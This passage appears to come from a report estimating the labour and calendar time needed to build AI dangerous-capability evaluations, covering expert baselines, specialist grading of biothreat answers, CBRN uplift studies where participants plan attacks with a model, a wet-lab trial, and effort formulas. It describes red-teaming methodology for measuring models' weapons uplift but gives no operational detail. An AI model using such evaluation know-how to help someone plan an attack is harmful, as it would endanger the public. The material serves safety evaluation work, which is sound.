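Experts' scores varied widely around the averages (0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1). On the DNA fragment task, the published percentiles, average and standard error are consistent with seven of the 12 experts scoring zero, four scoring 0.75 and one getting full marks. The full mark matters most for the pilot because it shows that a person can solve the task in five hours. On the robot task, no expert scored above 0.73. Two models later confirmed that the task was solvable by getting full marks in every run.

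The expert average on the robot task is imprecise because it comes from only nine people. Its standard error was 0.09, which puts the plausible range for experts of this kind at roughly 0.02 to 0.38. Halving that uncertainty would take about 36 attempts, or as many hours as the team spent on all three tasks. The extra precision would have made little difference here, because even the weakest model scored 0.51, above that range. A baseline this small is enough when models and experts score far apart, but it would be nearly useless for comparing them when their scores are close.

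Baselines can also be too low for reasons unrelated to skill. The baseliners had to make a "reasonable effort" to be paid, and they reported using most of their five hours. But Liu's team suspects the baseliners would have done better with feedback after an early task. Some might then have spent less time on background research and more on checking their submissions. If so, the published comparison exaggerates the models' lead over experts.

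OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether models can diagnose problems in laboratory procedures. It has 52 protocols, and 12 experts with doctorates provided the baseline. OpenAI's open-weight model scored below the experts at debugging protocols, even after extra training aimed at that skill. The same training raised its score above the expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats. A developer with a baseline for only the written questions might have concluded that the model outperformed experts generally.

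If each of the 12 experts attempted all 52 protocols at an assumed half hour each, the baseline took 312 hours, or about two person-months. Giving each protocol to only three experts would cut this to 78 hours, but one expert's mistake would then have a large effect on that protocol's result.

SecureBio saves time by giving each expert only the questions that suit their field. On its newer set of 100 questions about dangerous human pathogens, a score of 31% is higher than the median expert's. All 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored at least 48.3%. The comparison should have favoured the experts, because they answered only questions in their own areas while the models answered every question.

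### Three runs on a laboratory robot

Human baselines and automatic marking don't show whether a model's work would succeed in a real laboratory. Liu and colleagues tested this for the robot task. An assistant gave an OpenAI model the instructions from a commercial DNA assembly kit, photographs of the robot's work surface, and the location of each ingredient. The model wrote a script, and the assistant tried to run it. When the script failed to compile, the assistant passed the error message back, and the model consistently fixed the error in one attempt. The team confirmed the three successful assemblies by sequencing the DNA.

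The success rate was higher in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu's team thinks this is because the model did not always check its own work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept going until the script compiled. The software-only score may therefore have understated what the model could do with a little unskilled help, which a real attacker could also provide.

Three successes are limited evidence of reliability, because a method that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about one time in 20. The laboratory runs also used a different robot from the one in the benchmark. They show that a model-written script can work in practice, which simulated runs could not have shown, but they do not establish how often it works.

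### Grading 942 open-ended answers

Because the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark has no reference answers, Ackerman and colleagues piloted it by asking 15 specialists to grade 942 answers from one model. They included microbiologists, biodefence specialists and experts on covert operations by terrorists and states. Each specialist rated roughly 200 to 400 answers on five scales: accuracy, completeness, novelty, how likely a user would be to accept the answer, and how dangerous the answer would be if it became public.

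That makes 3,000 to 6,000 gradings, each with five scores, so an average of three to six specialists graded each answer. Assuming five minutes per grading, the work would have taken 250 to 500 hours, or 1.6 to 3.1 person-months. At ten minutes, it would have taken twice as long. Even at five minutes, a specialist with five hours a week available would have needed three to seven weeks. Each new model the project tests requires the same amount of specialist time again.

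Rating the answers on several scales made the model look far less dangerous than if specialists had judged accuracy alone. On accuracy, 88% of the answers passed the lower of two thresholds for concern, which earned the model an F on the team's grading scheme. But many of those answers were too incomplete or too harmless to be much use to an attacker. Only 10% passed the threshold for accuracy, completeness and danger combined, which earned the model an A on that measure.

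The project lost time to problems with its grading software. Twelve specialists used an older tool that listed all their answers at once, and three tried a prototype that showed one at a time. The prototype sometimes skipped answers, so the team had to confirm that the fault had not damaged the scores already entered, move those scores into the older tool, and have the specialists grade the skipped answers. Users of the older tool had trouble navigating the list and reading long answers. Some scores were missing, and the team went back to the specialists for corrections as time allowed.

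The damage was limited because only three people used the prototype and the team had prepared a spare copy of the older tool for each of them. The team could also have rehearsed with harmless answers. Two staff members grading 50 each, at five minutes per answer, would have needed only about eight hours in total and might well have found the fault before it wasted any specialist's time.

The team handled disagreement by discarding any score more than a quarter of the scale from the median, or more than 2.5 points on a ten-point scale. This changed the medians by less than 2%, but it also removed the disagreements that would help show whether specialists grade consistently. A discarded score may also have come from the only grader who had done the work in question. The team mentions an alternative, the Delphi method, in which experts typically see one another's scores and then revise their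 own, but this would have taken more time and money.

### More than 500 people playing attackers

An uplift study tests what people can do with a model's answers, which grading the answers alone does not show. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Participants played an attacker from a written profile and had to plan a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, so they were red-teamers as well as experimental subjects.

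The organisers invited more than 7,000 people to recruit 527 usable participants, or about 13 invitations for each. In most of the four fields, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it, because the study concerned people with a little training. Over 2,000 people registered, and staff checked every registration by hand before participants wrote their plans. At an assumed ten minutes each, 2,000 checks would have taken 2.1 person-months.

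One group planned with internet search alone, and another planned with the model from the start. The third used internet search on the first day, then returned on a second day to improve the same plan with the model. A model might be good at improving an existing plan but poor at starting one, so this arrangement tests the two separately. First-day sessions lasted six hours and second-day sessions lasted four.

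The published group sizes add up to 531, four more than the reported total. By those figures, participants wrote about 700 plans and spent about 3,900 hours, or 24 person-months. Each facilitator looked after five to 15 people, which adds 260 to 780 hours of facilitator time. Facilitators also checked the finished plans and removed phrases that would have revealed to a grader that the author had used a model.

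Two technical specialists and two operational specialists, who knew about terrorism, policing or military work, graded each plan. Each technical specialist gave three scores for every stage and two for the whole plan, so a five-stage plan needed 17 scores from each of them. An extra grader joined when two scores were too far apart, for example by three or more points on an 11-point scale. Four to six gradings per plan make 2,800 to 4,250 in total. At an assumed half hour each, these took 1,400 to 2,100 hours, or about nine to 13 person-months.

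The specialists did not share the grading equally. Largely the same technical specialists graded both the radiological and the nuclear plans. If the overlap was complete, there were 35 technical and 32 operational specialists, which matches the reported total of 67. Each of the 11 people covering radiological and nuclear plans would then have graded at least 62 plans, compared with about 30 for each chemist or biologist. In a study of this kind, the nuclear grading could finish weeks after the biology grading.

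The study counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score by at least a tenth of its range, the improvement was statistically significant, and both conditions held for new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test. Yet specialists rated some of the model's instructions as expert-level or better in all four fields, from 19% of cases in biology to 69% in chemistry. A red-team exercise without a comparison group would have produced only those ratings. It could have shown that the model sometimes gives alarming answers, but not that people plan better with it than with a search engine.

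The two kinds of specialist also disagreed about the same plans. For biological plans written with the model's help, technical specialists put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, while operational specialists put it at 25%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure when they judged whether the plans were reliable enough to be worrying. That choice is defensible, since a plan has to work both technically and operationally, but it makes the result depend heavily on who grades the plans. Researchers can't settle the disagreement by experiment because they may not carry out the plans.

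Amazon changed the model's training and content filters after the radiological result. In follow-up tests with the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A commissioner should budget for repeating at least some of this work.

### A cheaper trial with 20 people

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a much smaller trial. Before releasing Beam, its developer, Reflection, wanted to know whether it would help a beginner more than Kimi K3, a model that was already available. Ten people used each model, none with a background in science or engineering. Each person spent five hours planning the reconstruction of a pandemic virus in a laboratory, for a total of 100 hours, or 0.6 person-months.

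Most of the specialist work went into the rubric. Two outside experts on the virus helped Nemesys Insights choose 14 indicators of a workable plan and set a pass mark for each. They left out several key indicators so that the rubric would not become an information hazard, which meant that nobody could earn credit for those steps. Having only one marker saved time but made it impossible to measure agreement between markers.

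Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. Those using Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 and those using Beam averaged 0.4, but one person using Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would be about 1.1. The report describes a slight safety advantage for Beam in this sample and concludes that neither model gives beginners material help.

Nearly all the scores were zero, which suggests that most of these people did not get very far with either model in five hours. But the trial had no group with internet search alone, so it could not measure what either model adds to ordinary sources. It was also too small to rule out help for a minority. If one beginner in ten could write a dangerous plan with a model's help, a group of ten would contain no such person 35% of the time. An attacker could be one of the exceptions, so the single score of 56 arguably deserves more attention than the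 medians.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Writing a good plan does not show that a person could carry it out. Hong and colleagues tested practical skill in their laboratory trial, where beginners worked on harmless stand-ins for the steps of building a virus. Nine people completed the core tasks, 5.2% of the group with AI models and 6.6% of the group with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

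Beginners had done much better with AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found substantial uplift across eight sets of them, and Gupta and colleagues, comparing earlier studies, report that accuracy was 4.16 times as high with AI. Both studies used leading models from mid-2025, so newer technology does not explain the contrast. Hong's team suggests that beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph to a model.

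The laboratory trial took far more labour than any of the other pilots. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, which totalled about 22,600 hours, or 142 person-months. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and contributed to the trial, reports that the trial also needed four people's dedicated work for over a year, or at least 48 person-months. They designed and piloted the laboratory tasks, obtained ethics approval, recruited the participants and ran the sessions. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant.

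| Pilot | Participants' time | Specialists' marking time | What it can show that a cheaper pilot cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench baselines (Liu and colleagues) | 175 hours (reported) | None, as software marks the work | Whether specialists can do the task in the time allowed |
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (Ackerman and colleagues) | None | 250–500 hours (at an assumed five minutes per answer) | How useful and dangerous an open-ended answer looks to specialists |
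| Beam trial (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | 100 hours (derived) | 10 hours (at an assumed half hour per plan) | Whether beginners get further with one model than with another |
| Amazon and Nemesys study (Gupta and colleagues) | About 3,900 hours (derived) | 1,400–2,100 hours (at an assumed half hour per grading) | What a model adds to internet search when beginners write a plan |
| Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | About 22,600 hours (derived) | Part of at least 48 person-months of staff work | Whether beginners can do the work with their hands |

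The trial's main result was uninformative because the organisers had underestimated the difficulty of the tasks. They chose the trial's size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were still much too high. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong's team says the work proved considerably harder for beginners than expert advice and pilot testing had suggested.

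The organisers overestimated how difficult beginners would find growing cells, because people usually learn sterile technique from someone beside them. More than half of the internet group managed it. Everyone had to pass a pipetting exercise before moving on, but so few did that the team lowered the standard on the second day.

Recording partial progress made the trial more informative. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore could not show that the models helped people finish, but it made a very large effect unlikely. The team fitted this combined model only after seeing how few people had succeeded, so the estimate deserves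 less weight than one from a planned analysis.

Hong's team recommends larger pilots or longer trials in future. A pilot with ten beginners would not have settled the question, because the chance that none of them would finish is about one in two if the true completion rate is 6.6%, and still one in eight if it is 18.8%. With 30 beginners, the chance that none would finish at the higher rate is about one in 500, so that result would have shown the organisers that their assumption was wrong. At the attendance seen in the trial, a pilot of 30 would have taken about 28 person-months in the laboratory and delayed the main trial by at least eight weeks.

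## Estimating person-months and a schedule

A commissioner can combine these stages in two formulas, one for labour and one for calendar time. Most inputs are assumptions, but the formulas show which are worth finding out first.

### The effort formula

The total number of hours is

H = S + (N ÷ q) × (d + r × v + c) + N × p

and the calendar time in weeks is

T = F + H ÷ W

The table defines the symbols and gives the values for a worked biology case. All of these values are assumptions.

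| Symbol | Meaning | Biology case |
|---|---|---|
| S | Hours spent specifying the threat | 0 (counted in the fixed steps) |
| N | Accepted items | 300 |
| q | Survival rate | 50% |
| d | Hours to draft one item | 4 |
| r | Reviewers per draft | 3 |
| v | Hours per review | 1 |
| c | Hours of sensitivity checks per draft | 0.5 (two checks of 15 minutes) |
| p | Piloting hours per accepted item | 1.5 |
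| W | Hours the team can supply each week | 100 (20 specialists at five hours) |
| F | Weeks taken by fixed steps | 14 |

The number of drafts is N ÷ q. Every draft has to be written, reviewed and screened, but only accepted items go on to the pilot.

### A set of 300 biology questions

At a survival rate of 50%, 300 accepted items require 600 drafts. Each draft takes 7.5 hours (four to write, three to review and half an hour to screen), so 600 drafts take 4,500 hours. Piloting adds 450 hours, bringing the total to 4,950 hours, or about 31 person-months. This is an average of 16.5 hours per accepted item.

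Twenty specialists each working five hours a week supply 100 hours a week, so their work takes about 50 weeks. The fixed steps add 14 weeks, so the project takes about 64 weeks, or nearly 15 months.

Writing takes 2,400 of the hours, reviewing 1,800, piloting 450 and screening 300. Rejected drafts account for 2,250 hours, or 14 person-months. At $50 an hour, the whole set would cost about $250,000. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy reportedly cost at least $200,000 and has at least 12 times as many questions, but those questions were much simpler to write, so the comparison is a weak check on the estimate.

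Some inputs follow published practice. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, *BioTIER* put every prompt through three rounds of expert review, and Li and colleagues had two experts judge the sensitivity of each biology question. The four hours for drafting are one more than the yeast question took, to leave time for finding an image or preparing data. The length of each review is a guess.

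The survival rate lies between two reported figures. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark kept about one candidate prompt in seven. *TSNBench (2026)*, a set of questions about computer networks that must deliver data on time, kept 939 of 1,326 multiple-choice questions, or 71%, after language models drafted them and five specialists reviewed them. People building a hazard evaluation also have to reject sound questions that are too dangerous or too easy to answer with a search engine, so a rate below 71% seems reasonable.

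The 14 fixed weeks might consist of four for specification, six for recruiting and vetting, and four for legal review. That total is optimistic for a project that needs security clearances. If vetting took 146 days, the latest projected US figure for high-risk posts, the fixed steps would take 29 weeks and the whole project 79.

The 31 person-months do not include specification work. Writing the queries for the bacterial schema took an estimated 250 to 500 hours, and a similar effort here would add 5% to 10% to the total.

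### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Change | Hours | Person-months | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,950 | 31 | 64 |
| Survival rate of 25% | 9,450 | 59 | 109 |
| Survival rate of 75% | 3,450 | 22 | 49 |
| Two hours to draft an item | 3,750 | 23 | 52 |
| Eight hours to draft an item | 7,350 | 46 | 88 |
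| 2.5 hours a week from each specialist | 4,950 | 31 | 113 |
| Ten hours a week from each specialist | 4,950 | 31 | 39 |

Labour depends most on the survival rate. Halving it adds 28 person-months, while doubling the drafting time adds 15. Calendar time depends slightly more on specialists' weekly availability than on the survival rate. Halving the hours each specialist can spare adds about 50 weeks, halving the survival rate adds 45, and doubling the drafting time adds 24.

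Compared with a survival rate of 50%, a rate of 75% saves 1,500 hours, but a rate of 25% adds 4,500. A commissioner who thinks 25% and 75% equally likely should therefore expect to need 6,450 hours on average, 30% more than at 50%. Budgeting for a 50% rate would probably leave the project short of money.

### What the formulas leave out

A team would reject some bad drafts before they had all three reviews. If half of the 300 rejected drafts were dropped after their first review, the team would save 2.5 hours on each, or 375 hours in total. Repairs would use up much of that saving. The specialists who reviewed *TSNBench* revised 185 questions, about a fifth of the number they kept. If 60 of the 300 biology questions each needed an hour of rewriting and three fresh reviews, the repairs would take 240 hours.

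Pilots also reveal faults in the questions. *APEX-Agents (2026)* describes a test of AI agents on professional tasks, written by people such as former consultants, investment bankers and corporate lawyers. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks attempted 96 of them, a fifth of the set. They found minor problems with the prompt, rubric or accompanying data in 10% of those 96, and the team then made similar corrections in the rest of the set. If a biology pilot revealed faults serious enough to remove a tenth of the questions, its team would have to start with enough drafts for 333 questions, and the total would rise to 5,500 hours.

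The calendar formula is exact only if specialists are interchangeable and never wait for one another. Real projects don't fully meet these conditions, so the formula gives close to the shortest possible schedule for a given team.

Neither formula includes the labour needed to use the finished evaluation. If specialists have to mark open-ended answers by hand, as in the bacterial pilot, marking 300 answers four times each, at five minutes per marking, would take 100 hours per AI model. Ackerman and colleagues suggest rerunning their evaluation before releasing each new version of a model. Ten such tests would take 1,000 hours, a fifth of the labour needed to build the set.

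### A smaller chemistry set and a cyber suite

The same formulas work for other evaluations with different inputs. In the table below, the chemistry set has 100 questions and the cyber suite has 40 tasks, each with a single target system. Three values in a cell are the low, central and high cases.

| Input | Chemistry set | Cyber suite |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 70%, 50%, 30% | 100%, 80%, 67% |
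| Hours to draft or build | 2, 4, 6 | 8, 22.5, 40 |
| Total review hours per draft | 1, 3, 4.5 | 1, 3, 6 |
| Sensitivity-check hours per draft | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Piloting hours per accepted item | 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 5, 10 |
| Team hours per week | 50 | 80 |
| Weeks of fixed steps | 8, 14, 26 | 4, 8, 14 |

The central chemistry case uses the same inputs per question as the biology case, because no published chemistry project gives a better basis. It needs about 10 person-months, a third of the labour for the biology set, but takes 47 weeks, nearly three-quarters as long. The time falls less than the labour because the fixed steps take 14 weeks however few questions there are, and the commissioner has only 10 chemists, compared with 20 biologists.

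The cyber figures have a firmer basis. Zhu and colleagues reported that setting up an application and reproducing its flaw took 5 to 24 person-hours. The low, central and high cases use the bottom, middle and top of that range, plus an assumed 3, 8 and 16 hours respectively for writing the automatic checks, making a patched version and testing both. *CyberGym (2025)*, a large test of whether agents can reproduce known flaws, cites earlier research that put a human expert's time at about five hours, and much longer if nobody has published a usable demonstration. The central case therefore allows five hours for one person to attempt each finished task, and the high case allows for two people.

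A team that chooses its flaws carefully may be able to build working tasks from nearly all of them. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents (2026)*, a study of decoy systems for trapping AI attackers, planned 20 tasks in the style of CVE-Bench and allowed for replacing any that could not be built. The team built all 20, although one needed an older version of the software than planned. It could use old flaws, including one from 2017, and could install a ready-made copy of the vulnerable software for at least one task. A project that wants recent flaws should expect more failures, although Zhu and colleagues do not say how many flaws they had to drop from CVE-Bench.

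The central cyber case takes 1,500 hours, or about nine person-months. That is close to the eight person-months estimated earlier for the 40 flaws in BountyBench, but both estimates depend on assumed hours, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. With four engineers at 20 hours a week, the suite takes about 27 weeks.

### A graded uplift study

The estimate for an uplift study counts participants' plans instead of items, planning sessions instead of drafting, and specialists' gradings instead of reviews. Staff also have to check who is eligible and supervise the sessions.

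The low case resembles the trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, with 20 people planning for five hours each and one marker spending half an hour on each plan. With vetting and supervision, this comes to about 130 hours, or less than one person-month. The trial's result was not statistically significant, so a commissioner who needs a firm answer should budget for a larger study.

In the central case, 200 participants, split into two groups, each attend one six-hour session, and each plan gets five half-hour gradings. At the rate of registrations in the Amazon study that Gupta and colleagues describe, staff would have to vet about 760 people to find 200. The total is about 1,950 hours, or 12 person-months, of which specialists contribute only 500 hours. Participants with a little college science are much easier to find than specialists, so these person-months are cheaper than those for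 the biology set.

Longer sessions would raise this estimate. Anthropic gave participants in some of its bioweapon planning trials up to two days. If each participant worked two eight-hour days, with supervision increased to match, the central case would more than double, to 26 person-months.

The high case is the Amazon study itself, with six half-hour gradings for every plan and one staff member for every five participants. It comes to about 7,100 hours, or 44 person-months.

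The schedule adds up the time for the fixed steps, the sessions and the grading, because participants work at the same time and dividing their hours by a weekly total would be misleading. The low case assumes 8 weeks for the fixed steps, 1 for the sessions and 2 for the grading. The central case assumes 20, 4 and 5 weeks, and the high case assumes 30, 10 and 9. The nine weeks of grading in the high case are based on the workload of the 11 specialists who appear to have graded both the radiological and the nuclear plans. With three technical gradings per plan, each specialist would have had about 94 plans to grade, or 47 hours of work.

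### Person-months and weeks compared

The biology row uses the same low and high values as the chemistry set for inputs per question and fixed steps, but keeps its own figure of 20 specialists.

| Evaluation | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 300 questions | 11 person-months, 26 weeks | 31 person-months, 64 weeks | 78 person-months, 150 weeks |
| Chemistry, 100 questions | 4 person-months, 20 weeks | 10 person-months, 47 weeks | 26 person-months, 109 weeks |
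| Cyber, 40 tasks | 3 person-months, 9 weeks | 9 person-months, 27 weeks | 20 person-months, 54 weeks |
| Graded uplift study | 1 person-month, 11 weeks | 12 person-months, 29 weeks | 44 person-months, 49 weeks |

In the central case, the cyber suite needs nearly as much labour as the chemistry set but finishes 20 weeks sooner, mostly because the engineers work on it half-time while the chemists spare only five hours a week. If the engineers also had only five hours a week each, the cyber suite would take 83 weeks.

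Total labour can be a poor predictor of calendar time. The uplift study's high case needs over four times as much labour as the central chemistry set but takes only two weeks longer, because hundreds of people can write their plans in the same few weeks.

### Comparison with published dates

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has the clearest dates. Its sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, nearly 26 weeks after the last session. METR's figure of over a year of dedicated staff work implies that the eight weeks of sessions were less than a sixth of the project. Preparation, analysis and writing took most of the rest.

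In the central uplift case, fixed steps take 20 of the 29 weeks, a smaller share than in the laboratory trial. A planning study needs no laboratory or practical tasks, so it should be quicker to prepare. The estimate ends when the specialists finish grading, so a commissioner who wants a full analysis should allow more time. By then, the models tested may no longer be the latest. Two new models came out during the trial's eight weeks of sessions.

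In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten people without a science background took two months to do the written and multiple-choice tasks. The low uplift case allows only one week for participants' work because each person attends a single session. A study that asks a small group to complete many tasks should allow much longer, even if the total hours are modest.

For cyber tasks, the publication dates of the flaws limit how long the work could have taken. CVE-Bench uses flaws published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, and the paper appeared in March 2025, so the team had at most about 11 months to build the tasks, test agents on them and write the paper. The central estimate of 27 weeks fits within that period, but so would many other estimates. AISI's five months for Zero Energy is similar to the central estimate, although Zero Energy is a whole cyber range rather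 than a set of separate tasks.

The formula fits MRMR, the document-retrieval benchmark, worst. MRMR took three months, although each annotator had only about eight hours of work. At five hours a week, the formula would have allowed less than two weeks. Even with time added for repeated checking, dividing hours by weekly availability can make a schedule several times too short.

These comparisons test parts of the estimates, but none directly tests the central biology case. A direct test would require a project that published its number of drafts, its hours, and its start and finish dates. BioTIER comes fairly close. It reports the numbers of authors, prompts and review rounds, but not the number of drafts, the hours or the dates.

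### How wide the uncertainty is

The high biology case takes nearly seven times as much labour as the low one. It also takes about six times as long, assuming all 20 specialists work five hours a week. If they worked only half that, the high case would take over five years, and the evaluation would probably be useless by then.

If the inputs vary independently, they are unlikely to all reach their worst values together. A rough way to allow for this is to calculate the percentage by which each input alone would change the total, then combine these percentages as independent errors. This narrows the range from 11–78 person-months to about 19–54. The realistic range is likely to be wider than this because the inputs are probably related. A difficult subject makes questions slower to write, slower to review and more likely to fail.

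Experts' own estimates of time may be fairly good by comparison. For the 96 piloted tasks in *APEX-Agents*, experts estimated an average of 1.70 hours, 24% more than the 1.37 hours taken by the people who attempted them. (The paper gives 33%, apparently by comparing the measured time with the 1.82 hours estimated for the whole benchmark.) A 24% error in the drafting time would change the biology total by only about 12%. However, these experts were estimating how long a task takes to solve, and specialists may be worse at predicting how long a question takes to write.

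A project can reduce the uncertainty by measuring its first batch. Thirty drafts would take 225 hours to write, review and screen, less than 5% of the total. If 15 survived, the true survival rate would plausibly lie between 32% and 68%, and the whole set would take between 23 and 47 person-months if the other inputs were right. After 100 drafts with the same survival rate, the range would narrow to between 26 and 38 person-months. The team would also know how long its authors and reviewers actually took and how many hours a week they supplied. It could keep the surviving questions, so the measurement would add almost no work, but the commissioner would have to leave the final budget and delivery date open until the first results came in.

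## Why more money and more people shorten the work only partly

A commissioner who finds 64 weeks too long for 300 biology questions might hire more specialists. Under the formula for calendar time, a larger team finishes the specialist work sooner, but the 14 weeks of specification, recruiting and legal review stay the same.

| Specialists at five hours a week | Weeks of specialist work | Total weeks | Weeks saved per added specialist |
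|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.5 | 64 | |
| 40 | 24.8 | 39 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 12.4 | 26 | 0.3 |
| 160 | 6.2 | 20 | 0.1 |

The labour is 31 person-months in every row, so the fees need not rise much. But each new group of specialists saves less time than the one before, and the work would take more than 14 weeks however large the team. The table also assumes that the extra specialists exist, can start at once and work as well as the first 20.

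### Specialists with other jobs

The worked case needs so many people only because each has so little time. Twenty specialists working ten hours a week, or five working full time, would finish as soon as 40 working five hours a week. There is fairly good evidence that part-time work causes delay. For example, the document-retrieval benchmark MRMR took three months, although each annotator had only about eight hours of work.

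Higher pay could probably buy more of this time. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's 2026 safety decisions, estimates that research scientists who combine machine learning with biology earn the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. The baseliners for ABC-Bench, who needed some of the same skills, earned about $41 an hour. At $200 an hour, the worked case would cost $990,000 instead of about $250,000, which is expensive for a question set but about half the cost of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

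Evaluation organisations also compete for permanent staff. In a post published together with Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, SecureBio's executive director, Ben Mueller, praised his biologists and engineers for resisting better-paid work at biotechnology and AI companies. An organisation that depends on people accepting lower pay could presumably hire faster if it paid more.

Higher pay does not always buy more hours, because a virologist who runs a laboratory may have none left to sell. Full-time contracts also reduce quality, because specialists who leave the laboratory to write questions gradually lose the recent practice that made their questions valuable. Half-time contracts of a year or so might be a good compromise. Twenty specialists working 20 hours a week would finish the worked case in about 26 weeks, as fast as 80 specialists working five hours a week.

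### The same few people write, check and pilot

Suppose the 300 questions cover five narrow topics, each with four specialists, just enough for one author and three reviewers. Each topic needs 990 hours of work, which takes its four specialists 49.5 weeks. Doubling the team to eight specialists per topic cuts this to about 25 weeks. But if the commissioner can't find anyone new for one of the topics, that topic still takes 49.5 weeks and the complete set still takes 64. The 16 specialists added to the other topics then bring the delivery date forward only if the project accepts fewer questions on the slowest topic.

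Piloting makes the shortage worse. All four specialists will have seen the answers, so none of them can test the questions fairly. The project has to find a fifth person with the same experience.

More money can do little to increase the number of specialists within the life of one project. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes laboratory troubleshooting and protein redesign as work that has required years of training. A larger training budget today would produce more specialists only after most current evaluations had become obsolete.

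It is harder to say how small the pool of experts is. Anthropic's recent panels have been small. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a system card that also covers the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, describes a trial of planning for new chemical agents in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, the *Review* estimates that fewer than ten experts may have done the red-teaming, three of them in chemistry. A shortage of experts could explain these numbers, but so could secrecy, a deadline or a decision to spend money elsewhere. However, 57 virologists contributed to the Virology Capabilities Test, and Mueller reports that SecureBio has since built a large network of experts.

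A larger panel can be worth paying for even when it saves no time. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, two of the three chemists who rated the model thought it was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4. Three ratings are too few to tell whether the third chemist was unusually strict or had noticed something the others missed.

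Some projects may also define their specialists too narrowly. In an exercise with Mythos 5, small teams designed a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists did better than all three teams with plant disease specialists. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. If generalists were also about as good as specialists at checking questions, commissioners could draw on far more people. But a handful of teams is little evidence, and designing a plan with an AI model differs from spotting a subtle error in an answer key.

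### Secrecy rules

Some projects limit the number of people on purpose. In its submission on specialised biological models, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended that only small teams of vetted experts do red-teaming, because the results could show attackers what to do. A commissioner who follows this advice can't speed up the work by hiring 80 people.

Clearance causes a separate delay that higher pay would not shorten. If US vetting stretched the fixed steps to 29 weeks, even 80 specialists would need about 41 weeks.

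Secrecy can also keep evaluators from learning what to test. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had a limited understanding of who might attempt an attack and which capabilities they would need, partly because of restrictions on access to information. This is good evidence that money alone doesn't solve the problem, since Anthropic could afford to pay almost any specialist but would still need someone with authority over the information to agree to share it.

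The Johns Hopkins Center also proposed a secure platform where developers, government agencies and trusted evaluators could exchange methods and results. Building it would cost money, but agreeing on who may use it would probably be harder.

### Steps that must follow one another

A validator can't check a question before its author has written it. If each specialist sets aside one afternoon a week for the project, every handover can take a week. A question might go through drafting, three reviews in turn, a sensitivity check, rewriting, another review and a pilot, so about 11 hours of work would take eight weeks.

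This sets a limit that the calendar formula leaves out. With 160 specialists, the formula gives 6.2 weeks of specialist work, but no question could get through all eight steps in that time. On these assumptions, adding specialists beyond about 124 does not shorten the project, which takes at least 22 weeks in total.

Three reviewers could read the question at the same time and save two weeks, but they would all see the first version, including errors that an earlier reviewer might have corrected. Paying specialists to respond quickly would save more time. If each returned work within a day, the eight weeks would become eight working days. The work certainly has to be done in sequence, but the length of each wait is an assumption that a project can check with its first few questions.

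Pilots add another round of work. Repairing 60 of the 300 questions would take about 240 hours and piloting them again another 90, or 3.3 weeks in all for the original team. A team of 80 would have less than a week's work, but rewriting, reviewing and piloting would still take three weeks if each step had a one-week turnaround.

Evidence is patchy on how many questions need correcting after a pilot. The pilot for *APEX-Agents* found minor problems in 10% of tasks, but a pilot can also miss a serious problem, as happened in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. A team in a hurry may skip the second pilot to shorten the schedule, but then it won't know whether its corrections worked.

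### New recruits

The staffing table counts a new recruit as equal to an experienced question writer. Suppose instead that each recruit needs eight hours of training and four hours of extra supervision from an experienced colleague, and that 40% of recruits' drafts survive, compared with 50% of the original team's.

| Team | Weeks if recruits perform equally well | Weeks with training and more rejections | Person-months with training and more rejections |
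|---|---|---|---|
| 20 original specialists | 64 | 64 | 31 |
| 20 original, 20 new | 39 | 42 | 36 |
| 20 original, 60 new | 26 | 30 | 40 |

With these invented figures, quadrupling the team still cuts the schedule by more than half, although the labour rises by nearly a third. This suggests that training reduces the benefit of adding people but doesn't eliminate it. The loss would be much greater if recruits wrote plausible questions with wrong answers, because those take longer to catch.

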